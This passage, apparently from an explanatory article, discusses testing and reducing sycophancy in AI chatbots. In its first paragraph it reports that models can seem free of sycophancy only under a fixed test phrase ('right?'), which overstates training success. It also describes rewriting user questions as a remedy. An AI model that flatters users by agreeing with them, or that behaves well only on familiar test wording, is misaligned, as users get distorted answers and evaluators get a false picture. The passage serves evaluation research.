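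Tests that use a fixed phrase can make training look more effective than it was. Many of Parikh's newer models would seem free of sycophancy to anyone who tested them only with "right?". A better test would change its wording with each new release, as Parikh suggests, and would also give models credit for accepting correct suggestions, as Sinha's does.

Developers could also change the model's input instead of the model itself. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, the most effective remedy was to rewrite the user's question and give the answering model only the rewritten version. A chatbot could do the same with the tenant's message, though it would have to remove "30 days" as well as "I think". Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting may subtly change the user's meaning. Showing the rewritten question beside the answer could help users catch such changes.
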